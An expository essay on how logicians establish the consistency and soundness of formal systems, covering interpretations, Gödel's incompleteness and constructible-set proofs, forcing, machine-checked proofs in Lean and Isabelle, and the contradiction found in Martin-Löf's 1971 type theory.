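# How logicians test whether a new logic is sound, and whether the tests would work on a logic designed by an AI

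## What a consistency proof can and cannot show

A logic, or formal system, is a language with axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a machine to check each step of a proof. Logicians have designed many since the late nineteenth century, some as a foundation for all of mathematics and others to let computers check proofs. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's axioms led to a contradiction, and several later systems also led to contradictions. Anyone who proposes a new logic should therefore give other logicians a reason to think that it does not prove falsehoods.

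A logician can translate the new system into an older one that people trust, or build a mathematical structure in which the new axioms hold. A logician can also use a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to write down the new system's rules and the program that applies them, and to prove theorems about both. The same methods would be available if an AI system designed a logic that no human yet understood. Their usefulness there would depend on what they can establish about any logic, which is less than people often suppose.

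### Derivations, truth and a small model

A derivation is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A system proves a sentence if some derivation ends with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds that for a system to be formal, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. An algorithm can therefore check any derivation, even though finding one may take great ingenuity.

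A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a proof in an inconsistent system is no evidence for its conclusion. Soundness is a stronger property, which requires everything the system proves to be true in the intended meaning. A system can be sound for a particular class of sentences without being sound for all of them.

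Robinson arithmetic, known as Q, is small enough to show how these ideas connect. Its language has a zero, an operation S that takes each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It has seven axioms and no principle of induction. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... satisfy all seven, but so does a stranger structure, which Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Interpretability in Robinson’s Q*, take from the monograph in which Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson introduced the notion of interpretation. Add two new objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers, and extend the operations to them as follows:

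- Sa = a and Sb = b.
- Adding an ordinary number n on the right changes nothing: a + n = a and b + n = b.
- Adding a on the right of anything gives b, and adding b on the right of anything gives a.
- For an ordinary number n, n · a = a and n · b = b. Further, a · 0 = b · 0 = 0, while a · u = b and b · u = a for every u other than 0.

The ordinary numbers among themselves behave as usual, so only the cases with a or b need checking.

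| Axiom of Q | Why it still holds |
|---|---|
| Sx ≠ 0 | Sa is a and Sb is b, and neither is 0 |
| If Sx = Sy, then x = y | a is the successor of a alone, and b of b alone |
| x + 0 = x | a + 0 = a and b + 0 = b |
| x + Sy = S(x + y) | If y is a, both sides are b; if y is b, both are a; if y is an ordinary number and x is a or b, both sides are x |
| x · 0 = 0 | The definition gives a · 0 = b · 0 = 0 |
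| x · Sy = x · y + x | If x is a, the left side is b, because Sy is never 0, and the right side is something plus a, which is b; likewise for x = b. If x is an ordinary number and y is a or b, both sides are y |
| If x ≠ 0, then x = Sy for some y | a and b are their own successors |

A model of a system is a structure in which all the system's axioms hold. To get from a model to consistency, logicians must also prove that the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, which they do rule by rule. *what is a formal proof* (2016) works through a typical case, the rule for "or", which lets us conclude C from a proof of "A or B", a proof of C from A, and a proof of C from B. If the three premises are right, then A is true or B is true, and C follows in either case, so C is true. (This argument uses "or" to justify "or", which is unavoidable because a soundness proof takes place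 in a metatheory with its own logic.) Once every rule has been checked, induction on the length of derivations shows that whatever Q proves is true in every model of Q. S0 = 0 is false in the structure above, so Q does not prove it, and Q is consistent.

The same structure also shows that Q cannot prove even that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). In this structure, (0 + a) + a equals b, while 0 + (a + a) equals a.

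### Why a translation carries consistency with it

For stronger systems a model is harder to come by, and people who doubt the new system may also doubt the set theory in which someone built the model. An interpretation asks them to accept much less. It is a translation from the language of one system, S, into the language of another, T, under which every theorem of S becomes a theorem of T. Ferreira and Ferreira list what one has to supply:

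- a formula J(x) in the language of T, true of at least one thing, which marks out the objects that are to play the part of S's objects;
- definitions in the language of T for the constants, operations and relations of S;
- a proof in T of the translation of each axiom of S.

The translation leaves "not", "and" and "if ... then" unchanged. It restricts the quantifiers to J, so "for all x, φ" becomes "for all x, if J(x) then φ′", and "for some x, φ" becomes "for some x, J(x) and φ′", where φ′ is the translation of φ. Henri Poincaré gave an early example, long before the formal definition existed, when he interpreted hyperbolic geometry in the Euclidean geometry of a disc. The two systems need not be about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a simple theory of ancestors can be interpreted in arithmetic without implying that grandmothers are numbers.

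The central lemma is that if S is interpretable in T and T is consistent, then S is consistent. The proof turns a contradiction in S into a contradiction in T.

1. Suppose that S proves a contradiction, "A and not A". The derivation is a finite list of sentences. Translate every one of them.
2. Where the list has an axiom of S, its translation is a theorem of T. Insert T's proof of it at that place.
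3. Where a line follows by a rule, the translated line follows in T as well. If the original step went from "B" and "if B then C" to "C", the new one goes from "B′" and "if B′ then C′" to "C′". Steps with quantifiers need a few extra lines. To pass from "for all x, if J(x) then φ′" to the case of a particular object, T must first prove that the object satisfies J, and the definitions of S's constants and operations have to guarantee that it does.
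4. The last line is now "A′ and not A′", because the translation leaves "and" and "not" alone. T has proved a contradiction.

So if T is consistent, S is too. The argument does not depend on whether the objects of S or T exist, or on what their axioms mean. It gives a procedure for rewriting one finite text as another, so a very weak theory can prove that it works. Kurt Gödel's method of numbering makes this exact. It gives each sentence and each derivation a code number, so that "x is the code of a derivation of the sentence with code y" is a computable relation between numbers. The consistency of T then becomes an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), which states that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T. Ferreira and Ferreira state that when S and T have finitely many axioms, Samuel Buss's theory S¹₂ already proves "if Con(T), then Con(S)". Buss's theory allows only a severely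 limited form of induction and is far weaker than ordinary arithmetic. When S has infinitely many axioms, the procedure must also produce T's proof of each translated axiom, and logicians usually carry out such arguments in primitive recursive arithmetic, a modest theory of computation with numbers that few people have ever doubted. A sceptic about infinite sets can therefore accept a relative consistency proof between two systems of set theory without believing either system.

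### Gödel's second theorem

What the lemma yields is conditional: S is consistent if T is. David Hilbert hoped in the 1920s to do without the condition by proving the consistency of strong systems in a weak theory of finite texts. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, ended that hope. In a careful form, which follows Smith, in *Back to Basics*, it concerns any system T that meets these requirements:

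- T is consistent, and a routine computation can check its axioms and derivations;
- T contains Q, together with induction for formulas of the form "some number passes this computable test";
- the sentence Con(T) comes from a formula Prov that defines provability in T in the standard way, by following the definition of a derivation step by step.

Such a system T does not prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The system need not be explicitly about numbers. Set theory, for example, qualifies because arithmetic can be interpreted in it.

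The last requirement matters because it ensures three facts about Prov, which the proof uses:

- (C1) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- (C2) T proves: if Prov(A → B), then if Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- (C3) T proves: if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives the theorem from them in thirteen lines, which come down to this. A construction of Gödel's yields a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". So T proves that G together with Prov(G) implies 0 = 1. Apply C1 to that implication, and then C2 twice: T proves that Prov(G) and Prov(Prov(G)) together imply Prov(0 = 1). By C3, Prov(G) brings Prov(Prov(G)) with it, so Prov(G) alone implies Prov(0 = 1). Turned round, this reads "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)". Now suppose that T did prove Con(T). Then T would prove "not Prov(G)", and hence G; but from a proof of G, C1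 gives a proof of Prov(G), and T would be inconsistent. (The same three facts yield Löb's theorem, which restricts what a system can prove about its own reliability still further.)

Whether a system can prove its own consistency can depend on how the consistency sentence is worded. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a formula that counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent system this formula picks out exactly the provable sentences, as the standard one does. Yet a system can prove its own "consistency" when the claim is written with Rosser's formula, because the formula never counts both a sentence and its negation as proved. If someone announces a powerful logic that proves itself consistent, either the logic is inconsistent or the sentence it proves does not express consistency in the ordinary way.

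A system's genuine proof of its own consistency would have little value, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem's more serious consequence concerns other systems. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice, proves under translation everything that ordinary arithmetic proves, so if ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), neither can arithmetic or any weaker theory. A stronger theory can prove it, such as ZFC plus the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. But a proof that assumes all of ZFC and something more will hardly reassure a person who doubts ZFC.

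Consistency proofs for strong systems are therefore relative, and logicians rank systems by consistency strength, according to which consistency statements imply which others. The theorem concerns only what can be derived in the system itself, so it does not show that the system's consistency is unknowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for many theories a perfectly conclusive argument for consistency exists outside the theory. Most mathematicians would say Peano arithmetic (Q with full induction) has such an argument, since its axioms are true of the numbers and so cannot lead to a contradiction. But Ferreira and Ferreira report that Edward Nelson, Jacob Schwartz and Vladimir Voevodsky all expressed doubts about its consistency. No proof from stronger assumptions could have answered those doubts.

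### Consistent systems that prove false sentences

Suppose that the relative proof succeeds and that nobody doubts T. The new system S is then consistent, but it may still prove false statements. A first example comes from extending Q. The objects a and b need not be new. Let 0 and 1 stand for them, let 2 stand for zero, 3 for one, and so on. With the operations defined to match, this is an interpretation, inside Q, of Q plus the claim that addition is not associative. Nelson showed that Q also interprets a richer system in which addition is associative. By the lemma, both extensions are consistent if Q is. They contradict each other, and only the one in which addition is associative is true of the numbers.

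Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a more troubling case. Consider ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which is ZFC with an added axiom stating that ZFC is inconsistent. If this system were inconsistent, ZFC would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(ZFC), the statement that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove Con(ZFC) only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is also consistent, even though it proves in one line the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

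An interpretation would not expose the fault either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, T + ¬Con(T) is always interpretable in T for theories in this range. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) therefore passes the test that logicians use to certify new systems, with ZFC as the trusted system. Readers who are unsure about ZFC can use a weaker theory. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, observed that the same argument works with Q in place of the stronger theory, and that it can then be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic.

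The false theorem, ¬Con(ZFC), is the statement that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no such number exists. In that case ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves of each particular number 0, 1, 2, ... that it is not the code, but also proves that some number is. In a model of the system, the "code" is an object beyond all the ordinary numbers, like a and b in the odd model of Q, and nothing in the axioms distinguishes it from a number.

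Sentences of the opposite form, "every number passes the test P", are true whenever a consistent system containing Q proves them. Here P is a computation that always finishes with yes or no. Goldbach's statement that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes has this form, and so does any consistency statement. Suppose a consistent system S contains Q and proves such a sentence, but the sentence is false. Then some number k fails the test. Running the test on k is a finite calculation, and Q proves the result of every finite calculation of this kind, so S proves that k fails. But S also proves that every number passes, and hence that k does. This contradicts the consistency of S, so the sentence is true. Smith derives this result from a slightly more general fact, that Q proves every true sentence of the form "some number passes".

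The argument requires S to contain Q because a consistent system can still prove absurd things about numbers. For example, a system whose only axiom is "every number is zero" is consistent, since a structure with a single object satisfies it. But S need not be about numbers, or describe them well. Any interpretation of Q in S is enough, however unnatural, because it preserves the finite calculations.

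Consistency does not give the same guarantee for sentences of the form "some number passes". If S proves such a sentence and it is false, no single calculation can expose the error, because each shows only that one more number fails. For example, "this program eventually stops" has that form, and a consistent logic may prove it of a program that runs forever. Ruling this out requires a further property, 1-consistency, which is soundness for sentences of the form "some number passes". 1-consistency also covers some more complex sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every a there is a b such that a + b and a + b + 2 are both prime. A system that proves the conjecture also proves, for each particular number a, that some b passes. If the system is 1-consistent, all these consequences are true, and so the conjecture is true.

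In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who sees a proof of the twin prime conjecture in the proof assistant Lean and accepts, based on earlier work, that Lean's logic is free of contradiction. They argue that the mathematician should believe the conjecture, but consistency is not enough to justify that conclusion. They have to show that Lean's logic and a certain strong set theory, which the mathematician already accepts, agree on a large class of arithmetical sentences.

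An interpretation can also transmit truth if it leaves the numbers as they are. Ferreira and Ferreira describe the case in which J(x) picks out an initial segment of T's numbers that contains zero and the successor of each of its members, and in which addition and multiplication keep their meanings. All the ordinary numbers then fall under J, and if T is true, S is true too. The interpretations that certify falsehoods do not have this form. Robert Solovay found one that interprets in Q the claim that exponentiation sometimes has no value. So an auditor who has an interpretation can also check what it does to the numbers.

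### Rules, program and meaning

A consistency proof concerns a system of rules on paper. People who rely on a logic today usually rely on a computer as well, and this can lead to false beliefs that a consistency proof does not rule out. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates two questions. The first is whether the supposed proof is really a derivation in the stated system, which is a formal matter that a machine can check. The second is whether the theorem has the informal meaning people claim for it, which no machine can settle alone. Pollack takes the formal system as given. The rules of a new logic also need checking, so an audit must cover the rules, the program that checks derivations against them, and the meaning of the statements.

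Lean's manual makes much the same division for practical purposes. It separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means, then describes increasingly strict checks. In the strictest, the user writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through Lean's kernel (the small part of the program that checks every proof) and compares what the proof establishes with what the user wrote. According to the manual, this check still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that the trusted statement is free of human error and misleading presentation. The tool and its isolation must also be sound. The manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among those that may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and a newer version lists "unaligned AI" as one of the situations that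 call for the strictest check.

A logic's rules can be sound when the kernel, the program that checks proofs against them, is faulty, and the reverse is also possible. A kernel with a bug may accept a "derivation" that breaks the rules, even if the rules are consistent. A flawless kernel will accept a proof of 0 = 1 if the rules are inconsistent, because the proof does follow them. Interpretations and models are evidence about the rules. Evidence about the kernel has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a second checker written independently or from a proof that the code implements the rules.

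Meaning is the hardest of the three to check by machine, because the check compares a formal sentence with what somebody has in mind. Rosser's formula showed how a sentence can look like a consistency claim and be provable for a trivial reason. Bresolin and Mamino give an example that concerns the numbers themselves. Inside Lean one can construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). Set theory usually represents the numbers as certain finite sets, and in this model one of the objects that fit that description "codes" a contradiction in ZFC. No number in Nat, the type that Lean's users work with, codes one. A translation of arithmetic into Lean by way of that model would respect every axiom of set theory and still make a false sentence about numbers a theorem. Bresolin and Mamino therefore insist on the conventional translations, those that the users of each system regard as natural. An established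 logic already has users and conventions, but the designer of a new one has to say which of its expressions stand for the numbers, and an auditor has to check that choice before any theorem of the system can count as a statement of arithmetic.

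## The axiom of choice and Gödel's constructible sets

The best-known relative consistency proof concerns the axiom of choice. The axiom states that for every collection of non-empty sets, no two of which overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. The axiom is unnecessary if the collection is finite or a rule picks out the members. Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. One can take the left shoe from every pair, but no such rule works for socks, so only the axiom guarantees a selection.

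Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first member. No one could describe such an ordering of the real numbers, and Émile Borel and other French mathematicians objected to asserting that a set exists without giving a rule that defines it. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. This result did nothing to ease doubts about the axiom, but it is not a contradiction, because some of the pieces have no defined volume that could be added up.

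ZF is the axioms of ZFC without choice. Gödel showed, in a two-page note of 1938 and at length in a monograph of 1940, that choice is consistent with ZF if ZF itself is consistent. In *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* (2021, first published in 2003), Paulson highlights Gödel's remark in the monograph that, given a contradiction from the axioms with choice, a contradiction in basic set theory "could actually be constructed".

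### Building L in stages

Gödel's idea was to admit only those sets that a formula defines from sets already obtained. For any set A, let D(A) be the set of all subsets of A that have the form

{x in A : φ(x, a₁, ..., aₖ) holds in A},

where φ is a formula that uses only membership and equality, a₁, ..., aₖ are members of A, and the quantifiers in φ range over A alone. The stages of the construction are numbered by the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite: after 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. An ordinal such as ω, which is neither 0 nor the next one after some other ordinal, is a limit.

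- L₀ is the empty set.
- L at stage α + 1 is D(L_α).
- L at a limit stage is the union of all earlier stages.

A set is constructible if it belongs to some stage, and L is the collection of all constructible sets.

At the finite stages D includes every subset, because a formula can define a finite subset by listing its members. L₁ therefore has one member, L₂ two, L₃ four, L₄ sixteen and L₅ 65,536. D first omits subsets at stage ω + 1. L_ω is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on. There are only countably many formulas and finite lists of parameters, so the next stage is countable too, but L_ω has uncountably many subsets, by Cantor's theorem. The set of even numbers enters at stage ω + 1. Other sets of numbers enter much later, and ZF does not settle whether every set of numbers eventually enters.

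### Relativised sentences

L contains every ordinal and is too large to be a set, which complicates the claim that the axioms "hold in L". ZF can define which sentences hold in a structure that is a set. By a theorem of Tarski's, it cannot do so for the universe of all sets, and ZF cannot prove that L is smaller than that universe. Gödel therefore rewrote the sentences one by one. The relativised form φᴸ of a formula φ is the same formula with every quantifier restricted to members of L. Relativisation is an interpretation in the sense already defined, in which the formula "x is constructible" picks out the objects, and membership and equality are unchanged. To show that the axioms hold in L, one proves the relativised form of each axiom in ZF. Most of these proofs use the fact that L is transitive, meaning that every member of a constructible set is constructible.

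**Extensionality** is the axiom that sets with the same members are equal. Relativised to the constructible sets, it becomes the claim that constructible sets x and y are equal if they have the same constructible members. The constructible sets form a transitive class, meaning that every member of a constructible set is constructible. So x and y have the same members, and the ordinary axiom gives x = y.

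**Power set** requires, for each constructible set X, a constructible set whose members are exactly the constructible subsets of X. Each of those subsets first appears at some stage. Roughly, the replacement axiom of ZF guarantees that the images of a set's members under a definable operation form a set. These stages therefore form a set, so some L_α contains X and all its constructible subsets. The formula "y is a subset of X" then defines the required set over L_α, so that set belongs to the next stage. It may be much smaller than the true power set, but the relativised axiom requires only the constructible subsets.

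**Separation** is harder. It states that for every set A and every property φ, the members of A with the property form a set. Relativised to L, it requires {x in A : φᴸ(x)} to be constructible. But D allows only formulas whose quantifiers range over a single stage, and the quantifiers of φᴸ range over all of L. By the reflection theorem, for each formula φ and each stage there is a later stage L_β such that φ holds for the same members of L_β whether its quantifiers range over L or only over L_β. If L_β also contains A and any parameters, the required set is definable over L_β and enters at stage β + 1. The proof of reflection follows the way φ is built from its parts, so ZF has a separate proof for each formula. A single procedure, described outside ZF, generates all these proofs.

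### Why choice holds in L

Gödel next considered the axiom "every set is constructible", written V = L. Its relativised form does not follow immediately from the fact that every member of L is constructible, because relativising also changes the definition of "constructible", and fewer sets might fit the changed definition. The proof must therefore show that the definition is absolute, meaning that the relativised and original definitions agree for members of L. "Subset", "union" and "ordinal" are absolute but "power set" is not, so the proof depends on the stages of L using D instead of power set. Constructing L inside L yields the same stages, so ZF proves (V = L)ᴸ. Paulson found this the longest and hardest part to formalise.

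The axiom of choice now follows from V = L by ordinary set theory. Suppose that L_α already has a well-ordering. Each member of the next stage has at least one description, made up of a formula and a finite list of parameters from L_α. We can well-order the descriptions by numbering the formulas and ordering the lists first by length and then by their entries. We then order the new sets by their earliest descriptions and place them after all the sets from earlier stages. Repeating this through all the ordinals well-orders every constructible set. If every set is constructible, we can therefore choose the first member of each set in any collection of non-empty sets, which is the kind of rule that critics of choice had asked for.

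If ZFC proves a contradiction, then so does ZF + V = L, which proves the axiom of choice. ZF proves the relativised form of every axiom of ZF + V = L, so the interpretation lemma lets us turn that contradiction into one in ZF. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. Gödel could have used a simpler argument about models that are sets, by showing how to construct a model of ZFC from any model of ZF. Paulson points out that Gödel could not then have claimed that a contradiction in ZFC can be turned into one in ZF.

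The translation also does not change the natural numbers. They all belong to L, and their addition and multiplication are absolute, so an arithmetical sentence and its relativised form are equivalent in ZF. If ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture or the twin prime conjecture, then ZF proves it too. Anyone who trusts the arithmetical theorems of ZF can therefore trust those of ZFC, which is a stronger guarantee than consistency alone.

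### Forcing and the other half

Gödel's proof shows that ZF cannot refute choice if ZF is consistent, but it leaves open whether ZF can prove choice. The continuum hypothesis (CH), which states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, also holds in L. In 1963 Paul Cohen used a new method called forcing to settle whether ZF can prove choice, along with the corresponding question about CH.

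Cohen added sets to a model, whereas Gödel had restricted the universe to fewer sets. Cohen's method starts with a countable transitive model M of ZFC. This is a countable set that contains all members of its members and in which the axioms hold for the real membership relation. Because M is countable, it lacks most infinite sequences of zeros and ones. The possible finite beginnings of a new sequence G are called conditions. A set of conditions is dense if every condition has an extension in it, and G is generic if every dense set in M contains some beginning of G. M contains only countably many dense sets, so one can build a generic G by extending a finite beginning into each of them in turn. G is not in M, because for any sequence S in M, the conditions that disagree with S somewhere form a dense set in M.

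Every member of the enlarged model M[G] has a name in M, which is a recipe for building a set once G is given. A condition p forces a sentence if the sentence is true in M[G] for every generic G that begins with p. The method relies on two facts. First, each sentence true in M[G] is forced by some beginning of G. Second, for each sentence, a formula evaluated in M defines which conditions force it. Gunther, Pagano and Sánchez Terraf (2020) gave machine-checked proofs of both in *Formalization of Forcing in Isabelle/ZF*. One can therefore work out in M what will be true in M[G], and so prove that the axioms of ZFC hold in M[G]. To make CH false, one adds more new sets of numbers than CH allows and checks that doing so has not collapsed any infinite size into a smaller one.

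Choice still holds in M[G], which inherits it from M. Cohen added infinitely many new sets of numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, ... and kept only part of M[G], namely the sets with names that treat all but finitely many of the a's alike. (The names inside those names must do so too.) This smaller model contains the set A of all the a's, but not the sequence that numbers them. Suppose that A had a well-ordering in the smaller model. The name of the well-ordering singles out only finitely many of the a's, so some condition p forces an aᵢ that is not one of them to stand at a certain place in the ordering. Since p contains only finitely much information, there is another aⱼ, also not singled out, about which p contains none. Exchanging i and j throughout leaves the name of the ordering unchanged, but turns p into a condition that forces aⱼ to stand at the same place. The new condition is compatible with p,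 so some further condition extends both and puts two different sets in one place, which is impossible. A therefore has no well-ordering in the smaller model, and choice fails there.

The argument assumes that M exists, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZF. The assumption can be avoided because a contradiction in ZF with the negation of choice would use only finitely many axioms, and ZF proves that any finite list of its axioms has a countable transitive model. Applying the construction to a long enough finite list would then yield a contradiction in ZF itself. According to Gunther and colleagues, primitive recursive arithmetic is enough to prove the corresponding statement for CH, that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC with the negation of CH.

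If ZF is consistent, then, so are both ZF with choice and ZF with its negation. At most one of the two can be true of sets, so a relative consistency proof cannot be a reason to believe the axiom. It shows that choice brings no contradiction that was not there before. Gödel's proof gives V = L exactly the same certificate, and many set theorists think V = L is false, because it conflicts with strong axioms of infinity. (Choice itself is not wholly free of such trouble: Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2026), in *Large infinities and definable sets*, describe a tension between large cardinal axioms and forms of choice.)

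Rudolf Carnap heard Gödel lecture on the consistency proof at Brown University in November 1940. Van Atten and Kennedy quote a note that Carnap wrote afterwards, in which he suspected a difference between the undecidable sentences of 1931 and propositions such as the axiom of choice. One difference is in their arithmetical consequences. If ZFC is consistent, adding ¬Con(ZFC) to it produces a false theorem about numbers. Adding choice to ZF produces no new arithmetical theorems. Neither does adding its negation, because Cohen's models have the ordinary natural numbers, so no calculation could count against one and not the other.

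### The machine-checked proofs

Paulson carried out Gödel's proof in Isabelle/ZF, a version of the proof assistant Isabelle based on the ZF axioms. Isabelle checked the definition of L, the proof that V = L holds in L, and the proof that V = L implies choice. It also checked the relativised axioms of ZF, except for separation in its general form. Relativisation operates on formulas, and Isabelle/ZF allows reasoning about sets but not about ZF formulas in general. Paulson therefore proved each of the roughly 35 instances of separation that the argument needs, using nearly identical scripts. He also wrote about 100 encodings of set-theoretic notions as formulas by hand.

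Paulson did not machine-check the final inference, from these theorems to "if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC". He sketches how to rewrite a derivation line by line, and notes that textbooks usually treat the step as obvious. Even "choice holds in L" is not a theorem of Isabelle/ZF, because the two halves of the proof use different forms of V = L, one relativised and one not. Paulson writes that fixing this would require formalising set theory as a proof system and working entirely in the metatheory.

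Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, did formalise the proof system, in Lean and for CH. They defined formulas and derivations as data, so their final theorems are about derivations. No derivation from the axioms of ZFC leads to CH or to its negation. Their proof gives each sentence a value in a Boolean algebra, and uses neither L nor a countable model. A Boolean algebra is a system of truth values with "true" at the top, "false" at the bottom and possibly many others in between. Every theorem of ZFC has the top value in every such algebra. Han and van Doorn built one algebra that gives CH the top value and another that gives it to the negation of CH. In their talk slides, they put the work at 20,000 lines of code and one year.

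Their theorem does not include the condition "if ZFC is consistent". An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that ZFC fails to prove CH is also a proof that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof must rest on assumptions that go beyond ZFC. Gunther, Pagano and colleagues (2022), in *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, trace these assumptions to Lean's universes, types that have other types as members. They cite a result that Lean's logic with n universes proves the consistency of ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals. A person who doubts ZFC has no reason to accept the Lean theorem, but can still accept Gödel's conditional one.

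Gunther and colleagues worked in Isabelle/ZF. They assumed a countable transitive model of ZFC and constructed from it one model in which CH holds and another in which it fails. The assumption follows from the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal. The replacement axiom is an infinite family of axioms, and they also counted how many of its instances the starting model must satisfy for their constructions to work. They found that 21 are enough for the model in which CH fails, and 22 for the one in which it holds. Like Paulson, they did not formalise the relative consistency statement, because Isabelle's underlying logic has no induction over the formulas of ZF.

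The mathematics of the model in which CH fails was complete by the end of November 2020, but the formal proof took another nine months, mostly for bookkeeping about variables and showing that particular sets belong to particular models. Gunther and colleagues regard the definitions that lead up to the final statement as the weakest point in trusting the result. A few times they typed in a proof they knew by heart and found that they could not prove a supposedly trivial lemma, because a definition in the library meant something other than they had assumed. They had still been able to prove the neighbouring lemmas. They therefore supplied a separate file, meant for human readers, that traces the definitions from the basic notions of Isabelle/ZF to the main theorems.

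## Martin-Löf's first type theory and the contradiction found in it

Some consistency proofs have failed, unlike Gödel's 1938 proof that choice is consistent relative to ZF. In 1971 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a new foundation for constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must supply an example, and gave a proof that it was consistent. *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (Pistone, 2017) reports that Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in the theory the same year.

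### A type of all types

Martin-Löf's logic was a type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, 5 has the type N of natural numbers. A proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "B(x) for all x of type A" is a function that takes each object a of type A to a proof of B(a), and logicians write the function's type as (Πx : A) B(x). A proof that some x has the property B is a pair of an object a and a proof of B(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* credits Haskell Curry with discovering this correspondence between statements and types for propositional logic, and William Howard and N. G. de Bruijn with extending it to "all" and "some".

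Martin-Löf wanted every function to have a type as its domain, as Russell had required. He also wanted to quantify over all propositions, as in "every proposition implies itself", and to treat propositions and types as the same things. Pistone shows how these demands lead to a type of all types. A proof of "every proposition implies itself" is a function on propositions, so the propositions must form a type. Because propositions and types are the same things, this is the type of all types, V. V is itself a type, so it is an object of V, which gives the axiom V : V.

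The system needed little besides the Π types. One can even define False in it, as (Πx : V) x. A proof of False would be a function that takes any type and returns an object of that type, so it would give a proof of every proposition.

Martin-Löf had at least two uses in mind for such a strong axiom. Nordström, Petersson and Smith explain in *Martin-Löf's Type Theory* that he wanted a framework in which logicians could interpret other theories. The 1971 system easily accommodated arithmetic, second-order logic and Church's simple type theory, so one theorem about the framework would have settled the corresponding question for all three. The other use was category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. In *Normalisation et relation ensembles/types*, Coquand (2025) quotes Martin-Löf's 1971 argument that V : V supplies the self-reference needed to construct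 the category of all categories. Set theory has no such object, because it has no set of all sets.

### How normal forms give consistency

Martin-Löf wanted to prove normalisation, the property that simplifying any well-typed expression always comes to an end. The basic simplification applies a function to its argument. If λx.b is the function that takes x to b, then (λx.b)(a) simplifies to b with a in place of x. In a proof, this means proving a lemma directly for a instead of proving it for all x and then applying it to a. An expression is normal when it cannot be simplified further.

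Simplifying an expression does not change its type. If a proof of False existed and every expression had a normal form, there would therefore be a normal proof of False. Inspecting the possible forms rules one out:

- A normal expression of type (Πx : V) x with no undeclared variables must be a function λx.M, where M has type x.
- M cannot itself be a function, because x stands for an arbitrary type and need not be a type of functions. M cannot be a type either, because types have type V, not x.
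- M must therefore start with a variable, and the only one available is x. But x has type V, so it is neither an object of type x nor a function that one could apply to something.

This inspection is short and finite, so the only difficulty is proving normalisation. The approach goes back to Gerhard Gentzen, who showed in 1934 how to remove detours from proofs in pure logic and extended the idea to Peano arithmetic in 1936. In the version that textbooks usually follow, a procedure turns any derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation, which may be longer. But Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each derivation, and the procedure always lowers it. A contradiction in arithmetic would therefore yield an infinite descending sequence of ordinals.

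The ordinals are those below ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gentzen assumed that no computable sequence of them descends forever, which amounts to induction up to ε₀ for properties that a computation can test. A descent from ω shows why this is plausible. The first step can go to any finite number, however large, but only finitely many steps can follow. The rest of the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove induction up to ε₀, although it can prove induction up to each smaller ordinal. With Gentzen's proof, a sceptic can therefore concentrate on a single principle, which can be stated without the full induction axioms of arithmetic.

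In 1967 William Tait introduced a method that replaces the ordinals with a definition. A direct induction on how expressions are built fails because f and a could each have a normal form while f(a) had none. Tait therefore proved the stronger claim that every expression is "computable". An expression for a number is computable if it has a normal form, and a function is computable if it gives a computable result for every computable argument. He also showed that computable expressions have normal forms, so every expression has one.

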